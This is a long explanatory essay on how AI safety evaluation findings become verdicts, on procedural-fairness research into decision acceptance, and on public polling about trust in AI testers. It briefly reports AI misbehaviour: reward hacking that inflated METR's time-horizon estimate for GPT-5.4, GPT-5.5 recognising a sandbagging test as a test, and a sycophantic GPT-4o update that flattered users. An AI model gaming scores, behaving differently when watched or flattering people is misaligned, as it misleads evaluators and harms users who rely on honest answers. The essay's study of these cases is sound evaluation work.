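# Public and Regulatory Acceptance of AI Safety Evaluation Findings, and the Effect of Procedure on It

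## What is an AI safety evaluation verdict, and what counts as accepting it?

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can or will do things that might hurt people. Testers give the system questions to answer or staged situations to act in, then study its responses. Some tests check for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. Others check for bad conduct, such as lying, or for unfair treatment of a group. In others, testers try to get past the safeguards that stop the system from giving harmful help. Companies run many of these tests before they release a model, and often publish some of the results in a system card, a report released with the model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, describes the routine as testing, fixing, testing again,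 and then deciding whether to release.

Most people hear only the verdict of an AI safety evaluation, a short phrase such as "safe to release", "medium risk" or "biased against older applicants". A verdict is a judgement that somebody has drawn from findings, while a finding is only what the testers observed, such as a score, a failure rate or a way round a safeguard. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes the same distinction, using "evaluation" for a particular test and "assessment" for the broader judgement, which may also rest on documents and interviews. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes giving the two jobs to different people. Licensed outside bodies would test AI systems and hand over "evidence, not verdicts",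 and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would decide what the evidence means.

### From test to decision

Turning test results into a finding requires judgement about what to count. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model can finish at a given level of reliability. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Reviewers then read the runs and found that some successes came from reward hacking, meaning that the model had exploited a shortcut in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. OpenAI reports that when those successes were excluded, the estimate from the same runs fell to about 6 hours.

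Testers can also get too low a score because they did not try hard enough. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows. Another team gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could retry. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can prove an ability is present but can never prove it absent. They allow a partial exception for misuse by people. If testers are better than any likely attacker at drawing out a dangerous ability, their failure to do so is some evidence that attackers would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current testers meet that condition.

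A finding also has a limited scope. Kalkar and colleagues would tie each one to the version tested, its permitted uses, its users and the tools attached to it, so that a new version needs a new assessment. Applying a finding to a later version is open to dispute even if the original testers did everything right.

Turning a finding into a verdict requires a threshold, a rule for how much is too much. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines the persuasion section of OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o. OpenAI compared the model's attempts to persuade people, in text and in speech, with attempts by humans, and judged the results against thresholds it had fixed beforehand. Speech stayed in the low-risk band, but text "marginally" crossed into medium, and the card rated persuasion "Medium" overall. A reader might accept every measurement and still object to where OpenAI drew the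 line, or to rating the whole model by its text result.

Defining in advance which results would cross a threshold helps because nobody can then move the threshold to suit the results. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, lists this as a goal in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The companies have not done it either. OpenAI's framework, as Samadi reads it, leaves the decision to a judgement based on all the available evidence, and Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify exactly which tests will show that a threshold has been passed. Anthropic instead relies on a written argument for safety. That may be the honest approach while the science is young, but an argument written after the results are in is easier to distrust.

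The last step is from verdict to decision. A model that is over the threshold may still be released. Under OpenAI's framework, the company may release a model with "high" capability in a dangerous field once it judges the safeguards sufficient, so two people can accept the same verdict and disagree about the release. The decision can also depend on how the model is used. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the same model may screen job applicants and draft emails, and that perhaps only the first use calls for an outside check. The size of the response is also open to dispute, as it was when the US government acted on a single finding against Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

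### Three hundred clean trials

Suppose testers try 300 times to get harmful instructions out of a model, and the model refuses every time. The finding is zero failures in 300 attempts. What verdict does it support?

Call the true chance of failure on any one trial *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 300 times. The usual convention is to look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

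$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper about small medical trials, gives the general form of this. Doctors use a shortcut for it called the rule of three. If an event doesn't occur in *n* trials, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. Here that is 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were higher than 1%, 300 trials without an event would happen less than one time in twenty.

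The expected number of failures in use is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate, a formula that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also applies to language models. At the upper bound of 1%, a million uses would produce 10,000 failures. The real number may be zero, but failure rates between those extremes are still a concern. A model that fails once in a thousand times has about a 74% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, and it would then fail about a thousand times in a million uses. To lower the upper bound to ten failures in a million uses, testers would need 300,000 trials without a failure.

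So a company that announces "no failures found" and a critic who answers "not shown to be safe" are both telling the truth about the same finding. They differ in how many failures in a million they would accept, and neither has given a number. A rate of 10,000 in a million might be tolerable for bad cooking advice, but it plainly isn't for working help with a pathogen.

All of this holds only if the trials resemble real use. Medicine has long had this problem, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives reviewers two questions to ask of any claim that no harm was seen: how thorough was the search, and how many patients did the researchers follow, for how long? Realistic trials are harder to achieve with AI. Three hundred rewordings of one request are closer to a single trial than to 300. Attackers are not a random sample of users, since they keep trying and share what works. Evaluators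 also have to define "failure". The language-model study just mentioned first counts only harmful answers, then adds answers that did not refuse, then adds gibberish.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning showed signs that it was treating the exercise as a test of its conduct, compared with none in the comparison runs. OpenAI treats the result as both reassuring and a reason for caution, which seems fair.

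### Who tests, and who hears about it

*FLARE-AI* (2026) sorts evaluators by their distance from the developer into the company's own staff, contracted testers, and independent outsiders. Actual evaluators fit these categories less neatly. Non-profits such as METR test models before release by arrangement with the companies. The consulting firm Accenture agreed in September 2026 to put evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also run tests, though the AI Security Institute has written that the science is "too nascent" for independent tests to certify a system as safe. Academics and journalists mostly test publicly available products.

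An audit is broader than testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous outside checking of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its practices against relevant standards, with deep access to private information. The paper proposes four assurance levels to indicate how much confidence a conclusion deserves. The first matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible.

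Self-testing remains the rule in most places. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 for assessment by an independent third party, with some offering both. Whoever runs a test may not have designed it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, lists four possible developers of a test: a government, a government working with contractors, outsiders funded by grants, or the company itself. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), describes a 2025 exercise in which Kenyan researchers built tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. The published record does not show that Kenya ran any model.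 Readers therefore cannot tell from an institute's name on a joint report how much say it had.

Most audiences for a verdict rely on second-hand information. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), regulators cannot observe a model's abilities directly, so they rely on public scores, audits, incident reports and press coverage. Customers use scores as a stand-in for qualities they cannot check, and they get many of those scores through the news. Investors also watch the scores. Kalkar and colleagues add courts, insurers and the communities on whom the systems are used. Their scheme would give the full report to a regulator that needed to order corrections, and a short statement and pooled results to the public. Since so few people can check the test, acceptance of the verdict depends heavily on whether they find the evaluator believable.

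### Four responses

People who hear a verdict may simply believe it, as an insurer does when it reads that a model's safeguards held up and prices the policy accordingly.

People may also comply with a verdict without believing it. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to undergo an outside audit every year, and a company can fix the problems the auditor lists while still thinking the auditor was wrong. Both belief and compliance count as acceptance, because in both cases the person treats the verdict as settled. But compliance, unlike belief, is likely to last only as long as the law or contract that requires it.

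Uptake is a documented change that a company or a public authority makes in response to a finding. It is easier to count than belief. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for a specific and proportionate fix that the company had publicly credited to the outside finding, and found none for 154 of 179 findings of significant risk. A company that fixed a fault without saying so would fail this test, so the figure cannot distinguish firms that disbelieved a finding from firms that acted on it and kept silent.

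Open rejection, or contestation, is a public dispute of the verdict. People may dispute the evidence, the standard, the evaluator or the process, and each kind of dispute calls for a different answer. For example, a new test will not satisfy someone who thinks the threshold is wrong. Someone can also reject a verdict and still comply with it. Kalkar and colleagues would let a company correct a problem and file a reasoned objection in the same round, and would keep anything unresolved visible in the record.

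### Accepted and deserving of it

None of these responses shows whether the verdict was sound. That depends on the evidence, the threshold, and how well the test fits the use. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities, and a bank that could not get a AAA from one agency went to another. Investors widely accepted the grades, which did not deserve their trust. As Kalkar and colleagues recount, securities built on risky mortgages carried top ratings until the housing market collapsed.

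A verdict can deserve acceptance and still turn out wrong. A properly calculated 95% limit may miss the true value up to one time in twenty, even when nobody has made a mistake.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The update did well on the standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking with each model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and the users' response, and launched the update. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days and has called the launch "the wrong call".

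OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers is understandable. They had no score to support their doubts, and although some were bothered by the model's tone and style, none named sycophancy as the fault. But OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, so its good results had no bearing on that fault. The favourable verdict went beyond its findings, and someone could have noticed this at the time. The company has since said that it will add sycophancy tests and let such doubts block a launch even when the measurements look good.

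## Does a fair procedure make people accept decisions they dislike?

Few people can check a safety test themselves, but anyone can ask who ran it, who paid for it and whether the testers listened to objections. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how much such things matter, mostly in courts, workplaces and local politics. Their theory of procedural fairness claims that people judge how an authority reached a decision separately from what it decided, and that they will accept a decision they dislike if they think the authority reached it fairly. Hardly anyone disputes the first claim. A group of Swedish political scientists has tested the second in 28 experiments and thinks it is mostly wrong, at least for political decisions.

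### Why people care about the process

In the 1980s New Jersey tried to relieve its crowded civil courts by sending car-accident claims of up to $15,000 to short, informal arbitration hearings. Either side could reject the arbitrator's award and go to trial. Officials expected to save time, but cases took longer to finish and more of them ended in a hearing. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) explains that few of these cases had ever reached trial because most were settled privately. After the hearings were introduced, the share that settled fell from 92% to 45%. Both plaintiffs and defendants told surveyors that they wanted to tell their side of the story, and they rated this above winning.

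John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a legal scholar, started this line of research by separating two kinds of control. People have decision control if they have a say in the result, and process control if they can present evidence and arguments before the decision. Two parties who bargain have both. In an adversarial trial, they hand the decision to a judge but still present their own case. They have neither kind of control when an inquisitor both gathers the evidence and decides. Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine disputes and compare procedures like these, described without words like "judge" and "lawyer". A strong majority thought the adversarial procedure was the fairest. Their explanation was that people want to present their case because they expect a better result from doing so.

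In 1980 Leventhal, Karuza and Fry drew up a longer list of what makes a procedure seem fair. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, give it as six rules. The authority should:

1. apply the procedure consistently;
2. keep its own self-interest out of it;
3. rely on accurate information;
4. leave room to correct the decision;
5. represent the interests of everyone concerned;
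6. follow moral and ethical standards.

Several of these already apply to AI companies. Setting a threshold before testing helps a company be consistent, and a company that grades its own model has an obvious conflict of interest.

From the late 1980s onwards, Allan Lind and Tom Tyler gave a different explanation. They argued that people depend on the groups they belong to and judge their standing in a group by how its authorities treat them. People therefore look for neutrality and trustworthiness in an authority, and for signs of their own standing, such as politeness and respect. On this account, a litigant may value a hearing that cannot change the result. The account also implies that fair treatment should matter less when it comes from an authority outside the person's group, and several of the studies MacCoun reviews found this.

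Some of the best field evidence comes from the courts. Lind and colleagues pooled data on civil litigants who went through non-binding arbitration in federal courts in nine states. Whether litigants accepted the award depended more on how fair they thought the procedure was (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than on the size of the award (0.20). In a study of 996 workers who had lost their jobs, how the employer treated people during the dismissal was a better predictor of who would sue than the money they could expect to win.

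In a California survey by Tyler and Huo, trust in the police and courts and a sense of fair treatment predicted whether people accepted the outcome of an encounter (coefficients of 0.46 and 0.32) far better than the fairness of the outcome did (0.09). All three predicted compliance only weakly, with coefficients between 0.06 and 0.12. Tyler and Huo suggest that people comply out of fear of punishment whatever they think of the authority. If so, fair procedure affects whether people accept a decision more than whether they obey it.

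### Bad news and bad treatment

The theory's claim about people who lose is the most relevant to anyone who has to deliver an unwelcome verdict. Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 samples and found that, in most of them, the procedure mattered a great deal to people who got a bad outcome and relatively little to people who got a good one. People who got a bad outcome through an unfair procedure reacted worst.

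Greenberg gave 102 students a clerical task and paid some of them less than their work deserved. He also varied whether he had a valid basis for setting the pay and how sensitively he broke the news, then measured how much money the students stole. They stole most when he had both underpaid them and treated them badly. *Interactive Effects of Procedural Justice and Outcome Negativity* (1994) reports three studies of layoffs, which covered people who had lost their jobs, colleagues who had kept theirs, and people working out their notice. People reacted worse to more severe outcomes if they thought the procedure was unfair, but severity made no difference to the reactions of those who thought it was fair.

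There are several explanations of why a fair procedure might make people accept a decision they dislike. Robert Folger's is that people resent a loss when they can easily imagine a better result and nothing about the procedure justifies the one they got. A more self-interested explanation is that people accept a loss under a fair procedure because they expect to have a good chance next time. This would apply well to an AI company that expects its models to be tested every few months, but poorly to a group that expects every system to let it down.

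The 45 samples are weaker evidence than they appear. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's table includes only studies that found an interaction between outcome and procedure on at least one main measure. A footnote lists several others that found no interaction or the reverse one. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not attempt a meta-analysis because the studies measured such different things. In many of the field studies, a procedure counted as fair only because people said it was.

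### The Swedish challenge

*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) starts from that last weakness. An authority can change its arrangements, for instance by holding a hearing or a referendum, but it cannot directly change whether people think those arrangements are fair. A better arrangement wins acceptance only if it makes people see the procedure as fairer, and if that in turn makes them more willing to accept the decision. If either effect is weak, the arrangement does little to increase acceptance. Esaiasson and colleagues surveyed 500 articles on procedural fairness in 2009 and found that only 52 had varied the procedure experimentally, and only three of those had measured acceptance of a decision.

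In 18 of the researchers' own experiments, people read about a policy question, such as whether to ban religious symbols in schools, and said which result they wanted. They then learned who had decided (voters in a referendum, elected politicians or expert officials) and what the decision was. Most participants were Swedish high school pupils, but others were teachers, political science students, and travellers approached at Gothenburg's central station.

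In nine field experiments, school classes made a real decision about money. Researchers gave each class an average of about $290 to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party, and varied how the class decided. Afterwards everyone rated the fairness of the procedure and answered the question "How willing are you to accept and comply with the decision?" Unfortunately, that question doesn't separate belief from compliance.

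The experiment with the station travellers shows how an effect shrinks on its way through the chain. It compared a referendum on religious symbols with a decision by expert officials, and 312 people took part. The coefficients are in effect shares of the answer scale, so 0.1 is a tenth of the distance from the lowest answer to the highest. A referendum raised the perceived fairness of the procedure by 0.285. Each unit of perceived fairness raised acceptance by 0.378. There was also a direct effect of −0.011, which is indistinguishable from zero. The total effect of holding a referendum was therefore

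$$0.285 \times 0.378 - 0.011 \approx 0.097$$

Getting the result one wanted also made the procedure seem fairer, by 0.196, and it raised acceptance directly by 0.323:

$$0.196 \times 0.378 + 0.323 \approx 0.397$$

So the referendum did make people more accepting, but getting their way did four times as much.

In one of the classroom experiments, each class voted on the money. In some classes the researchers let the vote stand. In others they were openly unfair, siding with the losing option and making the pupils vote again. The table gives each group's estimated acceptance compared with that of pupils who had to vote again and also got a result they did not want. Esaiasson and colleagues found no sign in their data that procedure and outcome interact, so the two effects add up.

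| | Pupil did not get the wanted result | Pupil got the wanted result |
|---|---|---|
| **Researchers forced a second vote** | 0 (baseline) | +0.249 |
| **Researchers let the vote stand** | +0.135 | +0.384 |

Pupils who lost a vote were more accepting of the decision when the vote was fair, but they were still less accepting than pupils who won an unfair vote. These estimates come from a statistical model based on 210 pupils in a small number of classes. The votes decided who won, so winners and losers may also have differed in other ways.

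This was procedure's best showing relative to outcome. It was the only one of the 27 main comparisons in which the outcome counted for less than twice as much. Esaiasson and colleagues describe the effect of the outcome as "about twice as strong", which undersells their own results. A simple average of the 27 total effects is about 0.33 for outcome and 0.04 for procedure. The outcome effect was statistically significant every time, and the procedure effect only seven times. (The comparisons come from twelve data collections, so they are not 27 independent tests.)

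Esaiasson and colleagues then ran a 28th experiment on a random sample of 1,001 Swedish adults, about a ban on begging, a live political issue at the time. Acceptance rose by a negligible 0.024 when the decision was made by referendum instead of by the local council, and by 0.416 when people got the decision they wanted.

Arnesen reached a similar result in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, using two survey experiments on the general population. The experiments varied whether people could influence a decision and whether it went their way. In *The Legitimacy of Collective Decisions*, which sets out the design, Arnesen predicted that each would make the decision more legitimate. People who got their preferred outcome did find the decision much more acceptable, but having had influence over it generally made no difference.

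### How far the challenge goes

There are three reasons not to conclude that procedure is irrelevant.

Most of these experiments asked people to imagine a decision. Tyler, Lind and Huo (1999) distinguished between what people want from a procedure beforehand and how they judge it afterwards. Later researchers summarise their result as showing that people overestimate how much the outcome will matter to them. The Swedish data support this. When people imagined the decision about the class money, getting their way raised acceptance by 0.51 in one experiment and 0.53 in another. In the nine classroom experiments, where the money was real, it raised acceptance by 0.11 to 0.36. Procedure did not matter correspondingly more in the classrooms, where its effect averaged about 0.02.

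Most of the arrangements that Esaiasson and colleagues compared were also decent ones. Referendums, elected councils and expert officials are all normal ways to decide things in Sweden, and the researchers conclude that a decent democratic authority has little to gain by improving its procedures. An authority that starts with a crooked procedure may have more to gain. Of the twelve experiments that varied how a single kind of procedure was carried out, the one with the forced second vote had the largest effect on acceptance.

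Accepting a decision is different from supporting the people who made it. Magalhães and Abril, in *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, copied much of the Swedish design for an online survey of 939 people before Portugal's 2017 local elections, but asked how satisfied people were with the mayor's office and whether they were more likely to vote for the mayor. The fictional mayor had to choose between restoring run-down heritage sites and making public buildings accessible to disabled people, and always chose accessibility. This time procedure had a larger effect than outcome. Letting citizens speak at a meeting, instead of deciding behind closed doors, had a total effect of 0.42 on satisfaction, against 0.20 for getting the preferred project. Consulting independent experts instead of the mayor's party colleagues had an effect of 0.37, against 0.19 for getting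 the preferred project.

The stakes may explain part of the difference, since few people are likely to feel strongly about a wheelchair ramp. But Esaiasson and colleagues acknowledge that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over the long run even when they don't make people accept a particular decision. That matters for a testing body that expects to issue many verdicts.

### Judging the process by its result

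People judge a procedure partly by its result. In 25 of the 27 main Swedish comparisons, people thought the procedure was fairer when they got the decision they wanted. In the begging experiment, getting the wanted decision raised the perceived fairness of the procedure by 0.258, while holding a referendum raised it by only 0.123. This makes surveys hard to interpret. If people who accept a decision also say the process was fair, they may say so because they like the decision.

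It also casts some doubt on the arbitration figures. Lind and colleagues accounted for the size of each award, but whether a litigant sees a given sum as a win depends on what they hoped for.

Esaiasson (2010), in *Will citizens take no for an answer?*, found a similar gap in two experiments where an official always gave an unfavourable answer but behaved better or worse while doing so. People's impression of how fairly they had been treated mattered much more for acceptance than the official's actual conduct. People who believed they had a moral right to a favourable decision were less likely to accept the refusal, however well the official behaved.

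The psychologist Linda Skitka calls deeply held moral beliefs "moral mandates". In one of her studies, which MacCoun describes, these beliefs predicted better than judgements of procedural fairness whether people would accept a Supreme Court or legislative decision that threatened those beliefs. MacCoun doubts that people hold abstract values more passionately than litigants hold views about their own cases, and litigants do respond to fair treatment. He leaves open how far the effect of fair procedure extends.

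### When people expect bias

*Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions* (Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers, 2008) reports that the effect of an opportunity to speak depended on who offered it. The researchers asked 128 Swedish students to imagine working in a company's Blue department. A manager from the Red department would choose either them or a Red colleague to lead an important project. Some students read that the manager often favoured Red staff, and others that he never did. Only some could argue their case before he decided. The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they were to go along with the decision.

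When the manager had a reputation for being unbiased, students who could argue their case gave an average rating of 6.61, against 5.94 for those who could not. When he had a reputation for bias, being able to speak did not help. The average was 6.00 for students who could speak and 6.44 for those who could not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All four averages are close to the top of the scale, so the scenario does not seem to have upset the students much.

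In a second experiment, another 128 students experienced the decision instead of having it described to them. A supervisor, supposedly from a group with a different thinking style, awarded a bonus prize. The chance to give an opinion lowered students' intention to protest from 4.36 to 2.95 when the supervisor had a reputation for being unbiased, but the difference was only 3.83 against 3.63 when the supervisor had a reputation for bias. Students facing the biased supervisor were also somewhat more inclined to protest if they lost, though that result was only marginally significant.

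People seem to treat an invitation to speak as a formality if they expect nobody to listen, which may partly explain why procedure had a weak effect in other experiments. In the second experiment, the supervisor's good reputation came from earlier participants. Students in the unbiased condition learned that participants from both groups, including their own, had rated the supervisor as fair.

Consultation can also fail when the authority hears from an unbalanced mix of groups. Rasmussen and Reher (2022) ran survey experiments in the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany on how governments consult interest groups. Consultation did less to make the process seem legitimate when some types of group took part more than others. Policies that matched the views of the under-represented groups did not make up for this, which is one of the few results in which a good outcome does not offset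 a flawed process.

### Does openness help?

A fair procedure can help a lot when the alternative is secrecy. Magalhães and Abril told some people that the mayor had published all the documents on both projects before deciding, and others that the mayor had released them only afterwards and only on request. The difference had a total effect of 0.48 on satisfaction with the mayor's office. This was the largest effect among the three procedures they tested, and again more than double the effect of getting the preferred project. This was also the only one of the three experiments with clear evidence that people cared less about getting the project they wanted when they thought the decision was fair. But the comparison cannot separate people rewarding openness from people punishing the mayor for withholding documents, and the sample consisted of volunteers recruited through social networks.

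Explanations have also softened bad news at work. Brockner and Wiesenfeld review a study of 732 clerical employees at a financial company that banned smoking in its offices. How thoroughly the company had informed staff made the most difference to acceptance among the heaviest smokers, who had the most to lose. In a laboratory experiment, students lost out because of a rule change. Those who believed they would have done better under the old rules were angrier and more resentful, unless the experimenter gave a good explanation for the change.

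Giving reasons for a decision does not always make it seem more legitimate. *Matter of Life or Death* reports an experiment with 1,243 people in Finland about how parliament might decide on euthanasia. How legitimate people found the process depended most on whether they got the decision they wanted. Involving experts and citizens also made the process seem more legitimate. Presenting arguments for the decision did not, and may have widened the gap in perceived legitimacy between people who got the decision they wanted and people who did not.

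An explanation may affect smokers and supporters of euthanasia differently. A good account of why an employer changed a rule gives people information they lacked, whereas most people have already heard the arguments for and against euthanasia, and hearing them again from the winning side may annoy the losers. This is a guess, but it fits both results.

### From policy choices to safety verdicts

Almost all of these experiments concern choices with no correct answer, such as how a school class should spend $290. But a statement that a model refused all 300 harmful requests is true or false regardless of what anyone prefers.

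Thibaut and Walker argued in 1978 that inquisitorial procedures are best for disputes about truth and adversarial procedures are best for conflicts of interest. MacCoun doubts that anyone can separate the two kinds of dispute in practice. AI safety verdicts are evidence for his view, since each one combines a factual finding with a threshold that somebody chose.

The policy experiments should apply best to disputes about thresholds and releases, because people have interests and convictions about these choices, as they do about a ban on begging. Companies that want to launch a product and campaigners who want to stop it will mostly react to the result, and a consultation will probably win over few of them. The penalty for lopsided consultation should also apply if only developers and their contractors help to set the threshold.

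Findings differ from decisions because people's wishes should not affect the judgment of whether a model helped to make a pathogen. A hearing on a finding is useful if participants have evidence to offer. Otherwise it only lets them feel heard, and the evidence from Swedish classrooms suggests that feeling heard does little to make people accept a factual claim.

*The effects of direct voting and deliberation on legitimacy beliefs* (Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam, 2012) describes an experiment with 215 pupils in 12 classes. Some classes voted on a decision about money and in others the teacher decided, with or without a discussion beforehand. Both voting and discussion made the procedure seem more legitimate because pupils felt they had influenced the decision. The results did not support the idea that pupils thought the decision itself was better.

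The larger Swedish study appears to include the same experiment. Discussion before somebody else decided made the procedure seem fairer by 0.166 but raised acceptance of the decision by only 0.015. People need to think that a safety finding is right, and discussion did not achieve that.

A study by Skitka and Houston, which MacCoun reports, is the closest match to a safety finding because it is about a verdict of guilt. When the case was ambiguous, people's opinion of the verdict depended on whether the defendant had received due process. When people had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent, they thought a conviction unfair no matter how properly the court had behaved. Most people who hear that a model is safe have no evidence of their own, so the procedure should matter to them. Someone who has watched the model do something dangerous is like a person who knows the defendant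 is innocent, and no procedure will or should persuade them that the model is safe.

The arbitration studies are also closer to AI evaluation than the policy experiments are, since a dispute over a car accident is partly about what happened. But the litigants dealt with an arbitrator who either listened to them or did not. Members of the public who read about an AI evaluation never deal with the tester, and it is hard to see how a tester could show respect to millions of readers. Esaiasson and colleagues raise the possibility that procedure matters less for policies that affect everyone than for decisions about one person, such as a refused building permit. A verdict on an AI model resembles the permit decision for the company and the policy for the public. Fair treatment should therefore do more to help a developer accept a bad result than to reassure the public about a good one.

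The finding about expected bias seems to me the most likely to carry over to AI, because bias undermines a statement of fact more than it undermines a choice. Employees who suspect the Red manager of favouritism expect to be treated badly, but people who suspect a tester of favouritism also have reason to think the result is wrong. If the results in Ståhl and colleagues hold for AI, a company that tests its own model and then invites comments on the results will gain little from doing so until people believe it can be neutral. This prediction rests on two experiments with students, neither of which involved a factual claim.

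Disclosure could work better for findings than for policies, because others can use published test data to check a finding but can't settle a question like euthanasia that way. It could also backfire. Readers who learn that METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 roughly halved after reviewers read the runs might conclude that the testers are careful or that the estimates are unreliable. We can't tell from experiments about mayors and smoking bans which reaction is more common.

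MacCoun worries that people's desire for fair treatment leaves them open to manipulation, because an authority can give them a courteous hearing and then do what it already planned. Some of Leventhal's rules protect against this when the decision is a factual finding. Accurate information, correction of errors and evaluators with no stake in the result all make a finding more likely to be true, whether or not they persuade anyone. Politeness and a chance to speak may win acceptance for a false finding as easily as for a true one. A testing body that can make only one improvement should therefore make its mistakes easier to correct, even if a public consultation would be more popular.

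## Whom does the public believe about AI safety, and do audits and labels change that?

Most people have to rely on others to judge whether AI is safe. Pollsters have asked the public whom it trusts, and psychologists and marketing researchers have run experiments on whether audits and labels raise that trust. People clearly want outside checks on AI, but it is much less clear that the checks would change what they believe.

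### What people tell pollsters

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports the largest majorities, from a poll of 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June 2026 with a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. Fifty-five percent strongly supported a rule making AI companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" on their strongest systems, 34% supported it and 11% opposed it. The same total, 89%, supported independent review of those systems before release, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system.

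The same people were much less sure about an actual case. The US government and Anthropic were then in open dispute over the safety of Claude Fable 5, and Verasight asked, "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" The government was chosen by 30% and Anthropic by 14%, while 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Only 51% of the sample had heard of Claude, according to Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026).

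The question about disclosure offered four answers, from strong support to strong opposition, and no "don't know". People who had never thought about safety testing therefore had to take a side, and few people object to more information. Independent review had 89% support, and 56% of the sample had no opinion about the model, so at least 45% must have both backed review and had no opinion (89 + 56 − 100). Those answers are consistent, because someone who can't judge a model has a good reason to want a third party to look at it. Much of the support for audits therefore comes from people who have not yet decided whom to believe.

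Verasight also asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. Of the respondents, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% were unsure. So at least 19% of the sample would give the government the final say in general but did not pick it as the better judge of this model, and these people might accept its verdict without believing it.

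Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025. According to LeoDex's news summary, *Anthropic Survey*, 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI and only 15% trusted AI companies. Anthropic is an interested party, but it had no obvious motive to make AI companies look bad.

For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle of RAND, a policy research organisation, asked a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults which kind of body they would trust most to manage the most powerful AI systems. The options were their own government, another country's government, a private company, a public-private partnership, a partnership of several nations, or no overseer. People preferred the multinational and public-private partnerships, even though they had earlier rated American dominance in AI as very important.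 The government's lead over Anthropic in the Verasight poll therefore doesn't show that Americans want the government to judge alone. They may just like a company judging itself even less.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports much the same preferences from a survey in which people judged hypothetical regulations. They tended to prefer public oversight to private self-regulation, and international to national authority.

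Surveys that include other countries also find little trust in companies, but they disagree about governments. *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (Blösser and Weihrauch, 2024) summarises a 2021 survey by KPMG and the University of Queensland of 6,054 people in the United States, Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia. Respondents put the most trust in universities and other research bodies to develop and govern AI, and the least in governments and commercial organisations. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports the answers of 302 adults in Switzerland to an open question about who should award a safety label for AI. Of these, 49% named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company. Both the countries and the questions may explain the difference, since someone can want the government to inspect AI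 but not to develop it.

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares Americans' opinions of AI scientists with their opinions of scientists in general, using surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. In February 2025, 1,716 adults rated the trustworthiness of AI scientists at 2.97 on a scale from 1 to 5, and that of scientists in general at 3.56. AI scientists' lowest score was 2.33, for avoiding unintended consequences.

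The two groups scored nearly the same on self-correction. AI scientists scored 3.22 on having their mistakes caught, compared with 3.37 for the other group, and 3.11 on having fraud prevented, compared with 3.17. Respondents apparently doubted the motives and foresight of AI scientists more than their ability to find errors. If so, an AI company that publishes more about its internal checks is addressing a doubt that most people do not have. The question was about "AI scientists", though, and outside evaluators might have scored better.

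Political views made little difference to how people rated AI scientists. Liberals rated them only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with a gap of 1.32 points for climate scientists in 2023. These ratings predate the government's dispute with Anthropic, which could have changed opinions since.

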